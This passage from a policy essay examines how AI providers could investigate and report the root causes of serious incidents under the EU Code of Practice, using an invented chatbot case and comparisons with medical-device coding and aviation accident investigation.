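CADE adds that the AI Office should coordinate updates at least every two years, and that experience of enforcement may prompt changes. The chairs who led the drafting had also proposed regular reviews, along with continuing guidance from the AI Office on how to comply, in their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. On this view, the vague wording is a starting point. The AI Office reads the first few dozen analyses, sees what good ones contain, and the next version of the Code asks for that. This seems to me the best defence of point 8, but it depends on the AI Office being able to compare the analyses, which will be hard if every provider uses its own method without naming it.

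### What Signatories write down in advance

A Signatory could remove some of this uncertainty by publishing how it investigates incidents, but the Code does not require it to. Measure 1.1 lists what a Framework must contain, including when the company will run extra evaluations, what level of risk it accepts and who is responsible for what, but does not list a method for investigating incidents. Signatories also need only publish a summary of their Framework, and only if this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

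METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, hosts a November 2025 framework with a section headed "Serious incident response readiness". The heading is about readiness to respond, but a company can respond quickly to an incident without learning why it happened.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety measures in the Code's third draft with what leading AI companies had already adopted voluntarily. It came out in July 2025, before the reporting duty applied, so it could not show how companies would investigate incidents once the duty required it.

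### Three methods a Signatory could use

Suppose the chatbot's provider already had a filter to catch advice on dangerous mixtures, but the filter let the answer through. The customer's two products were an acidic limescale remover and a bleach cleaner, which release chlorine gas when mixed.

The simplest method is the **five whys**, which Toyota made popular in manufacturing. The investigator asks why the accident happened, then asks why about the answer, and continues until the answers stop being useful, often after about five rounds:

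1. Why did the customer inhale the gas? She mixed the two products.
2. Why did she mix them? The chatbot told her to.
3. Why did that advice reach her? The filter did not block it.
4. Why not? It recognised the names of chemicals, and the answer used brand names.
5. Why did it not recognise brand names? The team had only ever tested it on questions about chemicals.

The analysis takes an afternoon and ends with something the provider can fix. Its weakness is that each answer determines the next question, so two honest investigators can follow different paths to different root causes. At the third question, for example, the investigator could have asked why the model wrote the advice at all, and would have arrived at the shop's February instruction to recommend two products to every customer.

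A **fault tree** keeps several paths in view. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s to study the launch system of the Minuteman missile. The investigator puts the accident at the top and works down, noting at each step whether the event needed *all* of the conditions below it or *any one* of them:

- **The customer inhales toxic gas** (needs both)
  - The advice reaches her (needs both)
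    - The model writes the advice (needs both)
      - The shop's instructions push it to recommend two products
      - It fails to take account of how the products react
    - The filter lets the advice through (needs either)
      - It does not recognise the brand names
      - It is out of service
  - She mixes the products in a closed room

The investigator then uses the evidence to remove branches from the tree. The filter's log shows that it was running and passed the answer, which rules out the last cause listed for its failure. The tree also shows that fixing either the advice or the filter would have prevented the accident, since the accident required both to go wrong. But a fault tree contains only the causes the investigator thought to include, and it deals poorly with causes that are a matter of degree, such as an overworked team.

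The third method is **CAST** (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), developed by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It treats an accident as a failure of control. The investigator maps who was supposed to control what, from the regulator and the provider's management down to the filter and the chatbot. For each one, the investigator asks what it was responsible for, what it did, what information it had, and, for the people, why their decisions seemed reasonable at the time.

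In the chatbot case, CAST might show that the shop could rewrite its instructions without the provider checking the effect on safety. It might also show that two similar conversations in February never reached the filter team because the provider had no process for passing them on. CAST would find organisational causes that the other two methods can easily miss. But it is the slowest of the three, and it depends on the shop's cooperation, which the provider cannot compel. It lists weaknesses without ranking them, so the AI Office would still have to ask which mattered most.

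### Replaying the accident

The fault tree rests partly on assumptions about what the model and the filter would have done under other conditions. The provider can test some of these with a replay, which means running the logged input, including the shop's instructions, through the same version of the model again. The provider needs to do this many times because a model's output usually involves some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers.

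The provider runs the input 200 times with the old filter and 200 times with a repaired one that includes the ingredients of branded products. It then runs the input another 200 times with the old filter but without the shop's instruction to recommend two products. All the numbers here are invented.

| Set-up | Model wrote the dangerous advice | Filter blocked it | Advice reached the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
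| Old filter, shop's instruction in place | 61 of 200 | 3 | 58 (29%) |
| Repaired filter, shop's instruction in place | 57 of 200 | 54 | 3 (1.5%) |
| Old filter, shop's instruction removed | 10 of 200 | 0 | 10 (5%) |

The repaired filter cuts the rate at which the advice gets through from 29% to 1.5%. This drop of 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 21 to 34) is very unlikely to be due to chance. The model wrote the advice about as often in both set-ups, as expected, because the filter acts only afterwards.

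The replay also shows that the fault tree was wrong to treat the shop's instruction as necessary for the model to write the advice. The model still wrote it in 10 of 200 runs without the instruction. The instruction was a contributing factor because it made the advice about six times as common.

A smaller test could have missed the problem. With the old filter (first row), the advice did not get through in 71% of runs, so a provider that reran the question once would most likely have seen nothing wrong and might have reported that it could not reproduce the problem. Even ten reruns would all have come out clean about 3% of the time.

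The replay indicates only that, for this input and this version of the model, a filter that recognized brand names would very probably have kept the advice from the customer. The provider can check the actual answer more directly by running the logged text through the repaired filter.

The test does not prove that the repair is good enough. If a thousand customers asked the same question, about 15 would still receive the advice, and the replay did not cover customers who word the question differently. It also does not show that the repair is harmless, because a filter that blocked every answer would have scored a perfect zero. To check for harm, the provider would need to run ordinary questions and count how many good answers the new filter stops.

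The replay also cannot settle which cause was the root. Repairing the filter and removing the instruction each prevented most of the dangerous answers, and the replay gives no reason to call one the cause and the other a circumstance. A provider could therefore report accurate but selective results, giving only the first and third rows to blame the shop, or only the first two to sell a better filter. The replay also cannot show whether the filter team would have tested brand names if it had had more staff, because the provider can rerun the model but not the company's past decisions. To investigate that, someone has to read emails and talk to people.

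### When there is no single root

Some safety researchers object to the term "root cause". Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents in complex systems, argued in the late 1990s that such systems fail only when several small faults combine, so it is a mistake to single out one as the root. The chatbot accident fits his description because it required the shop's instruction, the model's mistake, a filter with a blind spot and a closed bathroom. An investigator who has to produce a root cause may stop at the first one that looks convincing.

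The objection is harder to answer when several AI agents interact. Suppose the customer's household assistant, an agent that runs on another provider's model, asks the shop's chatbot for a limescale remover. The chatbot recommends the acidic one, and the assistant adds it to a cleaning plan that already includes bleach. The chatbot had no information about the bleach, and the assistant had none about the limescale remover's ingredients. Each model's output was reasonable given its input, and the harm came from the combination.

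A replay is also harder. If the chatbot gives a different answer in the replay, the assistant's logged reply no longer responds to it. The provider would have to run both agents together, but it has access to only one. With thousands of agents, as in the DseWiki case, a list of each agent's inputs and outputs might not explain what the group did.

The Code's wording leaves room for more than one root cause. Point 8 refers to "factors" in the plural, and Signatories must describe "any" failures of mitigations, not just the main one. "Root cause analysis" is also the standard name for this kind of inquiry, and using it does not imply that an incident has exactly one root cause. Appendix 1.3 lists sources of systemic risk that include interactions with other AI systems, "colluding" with them and poor coordination between them. A provider could use that appendix as a checklist of factors to consider.

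The reply answers the objection to the name, but a provider can still list five factors without explaining how they combined, and it only has to describe its own model's outputs. In the household example, each provider could write an accurate report in which the other's message appears as one of "the inputs used", and neither report would describe the mixture of advice that caused the harm. If both models carry systemic risk, the AI Office would receive both reports and could put them together. If only one does, the AI Office will have only that provider's account unless it asks for the rest, and the reporting provider can only recommend, under point 7, that it ask.

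## Medical-device reports: causes recorded in standard codes

For decades, medical-device regulators have had to compare companies' own accounts of causes. An EU device manufacturer writes such an account, as a Signatory does, but also picks standard codes for what went wrong, how it investigated and what it concluded. The codes let regulators count causes across thousands of reports.

### The duty to report and investigate

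Articles 87 to 89 of the EU's medical-device law, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), deal with serious incidents. The EU has since amended the Regulation, and its law database, EUR-Lex, dates the current consolidated version to 19 July 2026. This account follows the articles as adopted in 2017.

Under Article 87, a manufacturer must report a serious incident as soon as it has established that its device caused the incident or that there is a reasonable possibility that it did, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and two days for a serious threat to public health. The rule also covers incidents that could have harmed someone but did not, according to *MDCG 2023-3* (2023), the Medical Device Coordination Group's official guidance on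 these terms. It excludes expected side effects that are documented in the product information and quantified, according to Advisera's *Article 87*.

These deadlines leave little time to find a cause. Commenters in a 2022 table on the website of Pharma Deutschland, a German trade association, note that a manufacturer may have done only a superficial analysis by the deadline. A manufacturer that is still unsure whether an incident is reportable must report it anyway. If the investigation later shows that the incident was not serious, the manufacturer closes the file as "non-reportable" and explains why.

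Article 88 also requires manufacturers to report trends. They must tell the authorities about any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects if it could change the balance of the device's benefits and risks.

Article 89 requires the manufacturer to investigate the incident without delay and assess the risk it revealed. The manufacturer must tell the authorities before altering the device, or a sample of the batch, in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes (Advisera, *Article 89*). Article 73 of the AI Act copies this rule almost word for word. When the investigation ends, the manufacturer submits a final report with its conclusions. The national authority monitors the investigation and may intervene in it or start an independent one, so the manufacturer's account is not necessarily final.

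### The current form

Manufacturers report serious incidents on the Manufacturer Incident Report form, which the Commission publishes as a PDF and as a data format that a company's software can fill in. The Commission released the current version, 7.3.1, on 5 May 2025 and planned to make it mandatory that November, according to Mondaq's *Commission Revamps MIR Form for MDR and IVDR Compliance*. Errors in the form delayed this. *Updated European Manufacturer Incident Report Version 7.3.1* (Boldrick and Pugh, 2025) reports a corrected edition dated 22 December 2025 and a new mandatory date of 1 May 2026. Fimea's *Manufacturers of medical devices must report serious incidents using a new form* (2026) confirms the new date for Finland.

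On 7 May 2026 the Commission published its third update of the year to the report form, partly to repair the field for the manufacturer's final comments on the cause (Boldrick and Pugh, 2026, *European Commission Publishes Third Update of 2026 to MIR version 7.3.1*). The Commission accepts any edition since December 2025. Boldrick and Pugh also report that the Italian authority's online platform shows every imported date one day early. That is a considerable error when a deadline can be two days, and it shows that a structured form can introduce mistakes.

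*EU MIR Form 7.3.1 Mandatory Update* (Chen, 2026) lists a new field in version 7.3.1 for the "manufacturer awareness date of reportability", the day the manufacturer realised it had to report the incident. A company can learn of an incident weeks before it recognises it as serious, and with both dates on the form an authority can see how long that took.

The fields on causes are easiest to follow in version 7.2.1 of the European Commission's *Manufacturer Incident Report (MIR) for Serious Incidents (MDR/IVDR) and Incidents (AIMDD/MDD/IVDD)*, the predecessor of the current form. The field numbers in version 7.2.1 match those that Boldrick and Pugh cite for 7.3.1.

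In an initial or follow-up report, the manufacturer gives its preliminary results, the actions it has already taken and the further investigations it plans. In the final report, it describes its "evaluation concerning possible root causes/causative factors" and its conclusion. It separately answers "Is root cause confirmed?" and states whether it has reviewed the device's risk assessment and whether that assessment is still adequate. If it has not reviewed the assessment, it must explain why no review was necessary. It then gives the codes, the corrective actions with a timetable, and a count of similar incidents.

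### The code sets

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators that aligns rules for devices, maintains the codes in seven lists called annexes. Four of them cover the path from a fault to its explanation:

| Annex | What the manufacturer records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | The device problem: what the device did wrong | A mechanical problem; over-infusion |
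| B | The type of investigation: how the manufacturer looked for the cause | Testing of the suspected device; testing of a device from the same batch; trend analysis |
| C | The investigation findings: what it found | Microbial contamination; a software problem |
| D | The investigation conclusion: where it traced the cause | Device design; manufacturing; cause not established |

Annexes E and F cover the patient's symptoms and the effect on the patient's health, and Annex G covers the part of the device involved. According to MedTech Europe's *International nomenclature implementation in European incident reporting with medical devices*, the EU form has required codes for device problems and for the cause investigation since 1 January 2020.

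Each code starts with the letter of its annex, followed by two, four or six digits, as in A01, A0201 and A030102 (IMDRF's *Adverse Event Terminology and Coding Working Group*, 2017). The first two digits stand for a general term, and each further pair narrows it. A manufacturer that knows only that something mechanical failed can use a general code, while one that has found a broken spring can use a more specific one. In a training course on the codes, IMDRF (2023) recommends the most detailed code that the facts support and expects most reports to need several codes.

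A manufacturer can enter up to eight codes for the type of investigation and up to six each for device problems, findings and conclusions. It lists the most relevant device-problem code first. If no term fits, it may briefly explain why the incident is unique.

### A double key press

IMDRF's course introduces the questions behind the codes with the example of an unconscious patient attached to an infusion pump, a machine that delivers a drug at a set rate. A fuller version of the example, with invented details, shows what each code adds.

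On Monday 7 September 2026, a nurse sets a pump to deliver morphine at 5 millilitres an hour, but it runs at 55. The patient's breathing slows dangerously, and she spends three extra days in hospital. The hospital tells the manufacturer on Tuesday, so the initial report is due on Friday 18 September.

By then, the manufacturer has read the pump's log, which shows an entry of "55". Either the nurse pressed the key twice or the pump registered one press as two. The manufacturer can already code the device problem as over-infusion, because Annex A describes what the device did, not why. It writes in the field for further investigations that it will test the keypad.

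The manufacturer then presses the key 2,000 times on the hospital's pump. With the software that the hospital installed in July, the pump registers nine presses twice. With the previous version, it registers none twice. An engineer finds that the July update had shortened the interval in which the pump ignores a second signal from the same key. The final report, on 30 November, contains these entries:

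| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Possible root causes and conclusion | The July update made the keypad too sensitive; account of the test |
| Is root cause confirmed? | Yes |
| Risk assessment reviewed? Still adequate? | Yes; no, because it did not cover double key presses |
| Device problem (Annex A) | Over-infusion |
| Type of investigation (Annex B) | Testing of the suspected device; trend analysis |
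| Findings (Annex C) | Software problem |
| Conclusion (Annex D) | Cause traced to device design |
| Corrective action and timetable | New software for all pumps by 31 January 2027 |

The codes leave out much of the detail about a cause. "Cause traced to device design" would also fit a badly placed button or a weak battery. The coded fields don't record why the manufacturer released the update without testing the keypad, which is the cause that most needs correcting. That explanation has to go in the free-text evaluation, and a manufacturer can omit it there as easily as a Signatory can omit a similar explanation from a serious incident report.

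Suppose instead that the manufacturer had stopped after reading the log. It could have concluded that the user caused the incident by pressing the key twice. That explanation would have sounded plausible, since nurses do press keys twice. But the manufacturer could not honestly have entered a code for testing the pump. An authority that saw a code for user error and none for testing would know to ask why the pump had not been tested, and a computer can search all the manufacturer's reports for that combination.

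### Counting similar incidents

The manufacturer also states how many similar incidents it knows of and how many devices were on the market, for the year of the incident and the three years before. It gives these figures for the country of the incident, for the European Economic Area plus Switzerland and Turkey, and for the world. The number of devices matters because a popular product will have more incidents than an equally safe but rarer one.

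For the pump, the European figures might be these:

| Year | Similar incidents | Pumps on the market | Incidents per 10,000 pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 34,000 | 0.9 |
| 2024 | 2 | 36,000 | 0.6 |
| 2025 | 3 | 39,000 | 0.8 |
| 2026, to 30 November | 12 | 40,000 | 3.0 |

The rate has roughly quadrupled. If the risk had been constant, the chance of at least 12 of the 20 incidents falling in those eleven months would be about one in a thousand. That supports the manufacturer's explanation, because the sensitive software arrived in 2026.

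These figures depend on which incidents count as similar. According to Boldrick and Pugh, the manufacturer should normally count incidents with the same first Annex A code. Once it has a finding, it can use the Annex A and Annex C codes together. If the manufacturer had blamed nurses for five of the earlier over-infusions in 2026 and recorded no software problem, a count based on both codes would drop from 12 to 7. An early coding mistake can therefore hide the trend that would have revealed it.

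### The American form

In the United States, manufacturers report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on Form 3500A, usually within 30 days, or within five working days if urgent action is necessary to prevent serious harm. On the form, they describe the event, state whether they evaluated the device, and enter codes. The FDA matches its seven code types to IMDRF's annexes A to G, so an American report distinguishes device problem, type of investigation, findings and conclusion in the same way as a European one. The terms are the same but the code numbers differ, according to Emergo by UL's *Global Medical Device Adverse Event Coding*.

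A larger difference is that the FDA publishes its reports in a searchable database called MAUDE. Researchers can therefore study the quality of American reports, which provide most of the evidence on coded reporting.

### What codes are good for

A shared vocabulary makes reports comparable. If one manufacturer writes that its pump "delivered more than programmed" and another writes of "a flow-rate excursion", a search for either phrase misses the other report, but a search for a code they share finds both. IMDRF lists uses that depend on comparable reports, including measuring how often a problem occurs, assessing root causes and spotting patterns for a particular device or manufacturer. It also expects codes to help find new risks earlier than free text would. Manufacturers that sell worldwide can also describe an incident once for several regulators.

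Standard codes also make it harder for a manufacturer to hide that it does not know why an incident happened. A company can write two pages about an incident without admitting this, but the device form requires it to state whether it has confirmed the root cause, and "cause not established" is one of the possible conclusions. A regulator can then work out how often each manufacturer fails to find a cause, and ask why one fails twice as often as its competitors. A manufacturer can still tick "yes" without good grounds, but that is a definite statement an inspector can check.

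IMDRF updates the terms once a year and marks obsolete ones as inactive instead of deleting them, so that old reports remain readable. It acknowledges that the lists' level of detail is a compromise between precision and ease of use.

### How reliable coded reports are

Under-reporting limits any count of device problems, and standard codes cannot correct for it. In 1986, the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies, compared the device problems that hospitals had experienced with those that reached the FDA. It estimated that the FDA heard of fewer than 1%, and that serious problems were less likely to reach it than minor ones. Hospitals had no duty to report until Congress introduced one in 1990, so the figure is a poor guide to reporting now. But it shows that a database can miss nearly all the events it is meant to record.

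People also choose the wrong category. In 2021, Lalani and colleagues searched the written narratives in MAUDE for words that suggested the patient had died, and checked a sample by hand. They estimated that reporters had filed about 23% of the reports that described a death as something else, such as an injury or a malfunction. The study looked at the type of event, not its cause, but people probably choose causes no more accurately, since whether a patient died is about the easiest question on the form. The researchers used the narratives to find these errors, which is a good reason to keep free text in the reports.

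Handley and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 FDA reports on devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have contributed in 108 cases (25%). In another 148 (34%), neither the codes nor the text gave enough information to tell. Presumably one reason is that a hospital or manufacturer describing a wrong reading from a scanner has no particular reason to mention whether AI produced it.

The three studies show that reports can be incomplete and miscoded even when they use standard codes. They do not show how often a manufacturer's "cause traced to manufacturing" is correct, because none of them compared the coded causes with the findings of an independent investigation. The FDA also warns against using MAUDE reports alone to calculate how often events occur.

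### The draft form for high-risk AI systems

The Commission modelled its template for AI incident reports on the device form. In September 2025 it published a draft of the template, together with draft guidance, for reporting serious incidents with high-risk AI systems under Article 73 of the AI Act. The template has a field for the "Manufacturer awareness date of reportability", although the Act calls the company a provider. It also has fields for a "Lot/batch number", which chatbots do not have, and a "Firmware version".

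Another inherited field is labelled "Model". On a device form this means the product's model, as with a car. On a form about AI, a provider could reasonably enter the name of the general-purpose model inside its system. The AI Office would find that name very useful, but the template has no field clearly meant for it.

The template keeps the device form's free-text parts on causes. The provider gives its preliminary conclusions, then its evaluation of "possible root causes/causative factors", and states whether it has reviewed the risk assessment. The description of the incident must also cover "likely causality", which the corresponding field on the device form does not mention. The Commission left out every cause code, the question of whether the root cause is confirmed, the timetable for corrective action and the table of similar incidents.

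Omitting these fields fits poorly with the purpose of the reports. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, the first aim of the duty to report is an early warning system that lets authorities identify potentially harmful patterns, and the omitted fields make patterns easy to find. The lack of an agreed list of causes for AI failures is a reasonable defence for leaving out cause codes, since a bad list might be worse than none. It does not explain dropping the yes-or-no question on the root cause, which needs no list.

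The draft guidance defines a cause more exactly than the template does. It uses the ordinary test of whether the harm would have occurred without the incident or malfunction, and a probable answer is enough. But it limits causation to cases where people used the system as intended or misused it in a foreseeable way, and it excludes incidents due to "unexpected errors by the system-users". In the infusion pump case, an exclusion like this would give the provider a reason to accept the first guess, that the nurse was at fault, because it might then conclude that it had nothing to report.

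The guidance also gives examples of system changes that could undermine a later investigation into causes, including software updates to components involved in the incident, overwriting training datasets, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files.

The template's closing disclaimer about causation also comes from the device form. On that form, a manufacturer can confirm the root cause in section 4 and then sign a statement that its report is not a conclusion that the device contributed to anyone's death.

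The Commission appears not to have finalised either document. On 30 May 2026, its consultation page, the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), still offered only the drafts, more than six months after comments closed on 7 November 2025. Several passages of the guidance were blank, including the example for medical devices. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, Latham & Watkins had expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The delay matters less because the rules for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*.

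### The Code and the device form compared

The table sets the Code's nine points beside the device form and the draft for high-risk AI systems.

| Information | Code | Device form | Draft AI form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written account of causes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chain of events as a separate item | Yes | No | No |
| Inputs and outputs behind the incident | Yes | No | No |
| Failures of safeguards | Yes | No separate field | No separate field |
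| Recommendations to authorities | Yes | No | No |
| Whether the root cause is confirmed | No | Yes | No |
| How the company investigated | No | Yes, coded | No |
| Findings and conclusion in standard terms | No | Yes, coded | No |
| Similar incidents | Patterns from monitoring | Yes, with number of devices | No |
| Further investigations planned | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the risk assessment is still adequate | No | Yes | Yes |

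The Code requires a Signatory to describe any failure of a systemic risk mitigation, including a failure of governance, whereas a device manufacturer can complete every field of its report without describing the safeguard that should have prevented the harm. For the pump, the Code's wording would describe the missing keypad test more closely than any IMDRF code does.

The device form requires more information about how well the cause has been established. Suppose the provider of the limescale chatbot blames its filter after one engineer has looked at the log. Its report to the AI Office could read much like one based on 600 replays. A device-style form would require the provider to state how it investigated and whether it confirmed the cause. The provider would also have to report the two similar conversations from February alongside the total number of conversations, which the AI Office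 needs to tell a rare failure from a common one.

The Commission could add some of this to its template for general-purpose models without waiting for a new Code, since the nine points are a minimum. A provider could say whether the root cause is confirmed in seconds, and describe how it investigated in a few lines. Providers could leave blank any fields that go beyond their commitments, but the AI Office would at least see which ones they had not filled in.

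The full system of codes would be harder to transfer. IMDRF built its lists from terms that regulators and standards bodies already used, and AI has no comparable set of terms. The nearest device codes for the chatbot's accident would be "software problem" and "device design", which would apply equally to almost any language model failure. Codes are also mainly useful when there are many reports. The FDA receives well over a million device reports a year, far too many for its staff to read closely, whereas only a small number of AI companies have to report under Article 55. If they file a few dozen reports a year, the AI Office can read every one.

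## Aviation reports: causes found by an independent investigator

The AI Office may be able to read every report it receives, but that will not help much if a company has identified the wrong cause. After an aircraft accident, an investigator independent of the airline and the manufacturer is responsible for finding the cause. The companies also file their own reports, mostly about smaller events and under a separate law.

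### Occurrence reports

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires individuals who work in aviation to report occurrences, which are events that endanger an aircraft or a person, or could if nobody dealt with them. These individuals include pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers and the staff who fuel and load aircraft. They have 72 hours to tell their organisation, which then has 72 hours to tell the authority.

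Each report in the database must have a headline, a date, a place, a category, a narrative, a type of event and a risk classification, along with details of the aircraft and any damage. There is no general field for the cause, and the nearest is a field on the contribution of air traffic management. A pilot can therefore report that a warning light came on without explaining why.

The organisation looks for causes afterwards, when it analyses its reports to identify the hazards involved. If it finds an actual or potential safety risk, it sends the authority any preliminary results within 30 days of the original report. Final results, where required, are due in principle within three months. The organisation must also take corrective action and monitor whether it works. If the authority finds the action inadequate, it must ensure that the organisation takes further action.

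These periods start when someone reports the occurrence, so the company cannot postpone them by leaving the matter unresolved. In the limescale case, the provider heard of the accident on 10 March 2027. Aviation's timetable would have required preliminary results by 9 April and final ones by 10 June. Under the Code, the root cause analysis was due by 31 July, or later if the provider took longer to consider the incident resolved.

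The system depends on people reporting their own mistakes, so Regulation 376/2014 protects them. National databases may not contain personal details, and employers may not penalise staff for what they report. Subject to their criminal law, states also refrain from bringing proceedings over unintentional breaches that they learned of only through a report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk, and it does not stop injured people from suing. The regulation's term for this approach is "just culture".

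### Who investigates an accident

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the international rules on accident investigation in *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024), which it first adopted in 1951. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the annex's standards bind states unless they notify ICAO of a difference, while its recommended practices are advisory. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) adds detail for EU countries.

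Every accident or serious incident in the EU involving an aircraft under the common safety rules must lead to a safety investigation. The main exception is for light aircraft and some drones when nobody has died or been seriously injured. In aviation, a "serious incident" is one in which an accident was highly probable but did not happen. The Code would call this a near miss. The investigating authority decides how far to take each investigation based on the consequences and what it expects to learn.

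Each member state must have a permanent investigation authority that is independent of airlines, manufacturers, and the regulators that certify aircraft and license pilots. A regulator also has a conflict of interest, because it may have approved the part that failed. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, can send an adviser to examine the wreckage and attend tests, but the adviser takes no part in determining the causes or making recommendations. By this standard, the AI Office could not investigate AI incidents itself, because it supervises the providers and may have raised no objection to the safety measures that failed.

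The lead investigator has immediate access to the wreckage and control of the flight recorders, and can call witnesses. Investigators have free access to relevant records held by the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator, despite any confidentiality rules. Until they arrive, nobody may disturb the site except for safety reasons, to help the injured or with official permission. Everyone involved must preserve documents and recordings.

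The manufacturer still contributes its expertise. The states where the aircraft was designed and built can each appoint a representative to the investigation, and the representative's advisers often include the manufacturer's engineers. They work under the lead investigator's control.

### Air France 447

According to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance*, a summary by the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), the final report of an investigation has four parts: factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations. The conclusions contain findings, which are statements the investigators consider established, and the causes or contributing factors, including deeper systemic ones. A finding need not be a cause. For example, investigators often record that the crew held the right licences.

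On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. It came down in international waters, so France had to investigate as the state of registration. The French investigation authority, the BEA, published its final report in July 2012. One contributing factor, the pilots' training, runs through all four parts:

| Part of the report | What the BEA wrote about training, in summary |
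|---|---|
| Factual information | At 35,000 feet the speed readings became unreliable and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled (its wings lost lift). The two co-pilots had no high-altitude training in manual flying or in the procedure for unreliable speed readings. |
| Analysis | The failure surprised the crew, and the co-pilot's inputs were excessive for an aircraft at that height. |
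| Conclusions | Finding: the co-pilots had not had this training. Contributing factor: the absence of the training. |
| Safety recommendations | EASA should make regular exercises in stall recovery and manual flying compulsory, including at high altitude. |

The BEA examined the training records as well as the co-pilot's error of pulling the nose up when he should have pushed it down. The error alone would have been a true explanation, but reporting it would have helped prevent another accident only if the next crew happened to read the report. From the training records, the BEA identified a change that EASA could make for every airline it regulates. It recommended the change in July 2011, before publishing its final report. Regulation 996/2010 explicitly allows investigators to make recommendations at any stage.

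The BEA also listed weaknesses in how the industry learned from earlier events. Other crews had lost their speed readings in flight and had not applied the procedure, but nobody had corrected the problem. A regulator would have found this factor awkward to investigate because it concerned regulators as well as companies.

### Why facts come before analysis

According to *Investigation*, a guide to the report format, investigators analyse only information they have documented in the factual part. If an investigator of the limescale accident suspected that the filter team was understaffed, she would first have to record how many people it had and what work they left undone. If she could not, she would have to leave the suspicion out of the analysis.

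The separation also lets a reader accept the evidence and reject the explanation. Air France 447's recorders showed that the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and that neither pilot mentioned it. The BEA could not ask them why, so it offered several possible reasons, including that they took earlier brief warnings for false alarms. An investigator who doubts these reasons can still use the recorder evidence. The Code's nine points list the chain of events and the root cause analysis separately, but the provider may interpret events in the first and introduce new facts in the second.

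### Why reports exclude blame

Under Regulation 996/2010, investigators do not apportion blame or liability, and identifying a cause "does not imply the assignment of fault". Their reports must also protect the anonymity of the people involved. This makes it easier for witnesses to be frank. Investigators can also recommend better training even if nobody did anything wrong, whereas a court has to decide whether someone broke a duty.

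The regulation restricts the use of witness statements, cockpit voice recordings and investigators' drafts to safety investigations, because the rule would achieve little if witness statements went straight to prosecutors. But a court, or another authority authorized by national law, may release these records if it considers that the benefit outweighs the harm to that investigation and future ones.

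Investigators cannot control how others use their published findings. A court in Paris tried Air France and Airbus for manslaughter in 2022, ten years after the BEA's final report. In its position on Annex 13, the pilots' federation IFALPA argues that the word "cause" can oversimplify the many aspects of an occurrence and wants it replaced with "contributing factors". The EU regulation allows either term, but a pilot whose mistake appears first in a list of contributing factors would probably still feel accused.

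### Comments on the draft

Before publishing a final report, the investigators must invite comments on the draft from the authorities concerned and, through them, from the manufacturer, the holder of the design certificate and the operator. These parties must keep the draft confidential. Under Annex 13, participating states have 60 days to comment. The investigators then either amend the report to reflect the comments or, if the commenting state prefers, append them. This lets companies correct errors without controlling the conclusions.

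The procedure does not always work smoothly. In March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Ethiopian investigators attributed a faulty sensor reading to manufacturing defects, while the American investigation authority, the NTSB, attributed it to a collision with a bird. The NTSB agreed that the aircraft's software had contributed to the crash but thought the report should have covered the crew's performance more fully. The Ethiopian authority's final report, published in December 2022, linked to an outdated version of the American comments, so the NTSB published the current version itself.

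Anyone can now compare the two accounts of the sensor. Another company with reason to dispute a Signatory's report to the AI Office would probably not know what the report contained.

The investigators publish the final report, if possible within 12 months of the accident. If they need longer, they issue an interim statement by each anniversary. Bodies that receive a recommendation have 90 days to say what they have done or plan to do, or why they will do nothing.

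### Aviation and the Code compared

| Question | Code | Annex 13 and Regulation 996/2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds the causes? | The provider | An independent national authority |
| What triggers the process? | Serious harm | An accident, or a high probability of one |
| Who chooses where the chain of events begins? | The provider | The investigator |
| What evidence does the reader of the provider's account, or the investigator, receive? | The provider's description of available material | Recorders, records, witnesses and wreckage |
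| What does the account of causes cover? | Outputs and the factors behind them, including failures of mitigations | Findings, and immediate and systemic causes or contributing factors |
| Must facts stand apart from analysis? | No | Yes |
| Who comments on the draft? | Nobody outside the company has to see it | Authorities, manufacturer and operator |
| Who makes recommendations? | The provider, to the authorities | The investigator, to authorities and others, who must reply |
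| Does the account assign blame? | Reporting admits no wrongdoing | The investigator may not apportion blame |
| When is it due? | 60 days after the incident is resolved | Within 12 months of the accident, if possible |
| Who can read it? | The AI Office, under confidentiality rules | Everyone |

The Code has the advantage of speed. The AI Office would have the provider's explanation of the limescale accident after about five months, while the Air France report took three years.

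Under the Code, companies explain deaths and serious injuries themselves, whereas in aviation an independent investigator does this. Airlines also have to analyse their own occurrences, so a provider's report would still be needed alongside an independent investigation.

### The case for independent AI investigations

Zaheed Kara argues for independent investigations in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Kara points out that although several jurisdictions already had reporting rules, the public learned of recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the AI firms themselves.

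His main example is the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but the EU regime does not require an independent external investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The outside investigations, including METR's, were voluntary. Kara says they produced concrete lessons but that their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

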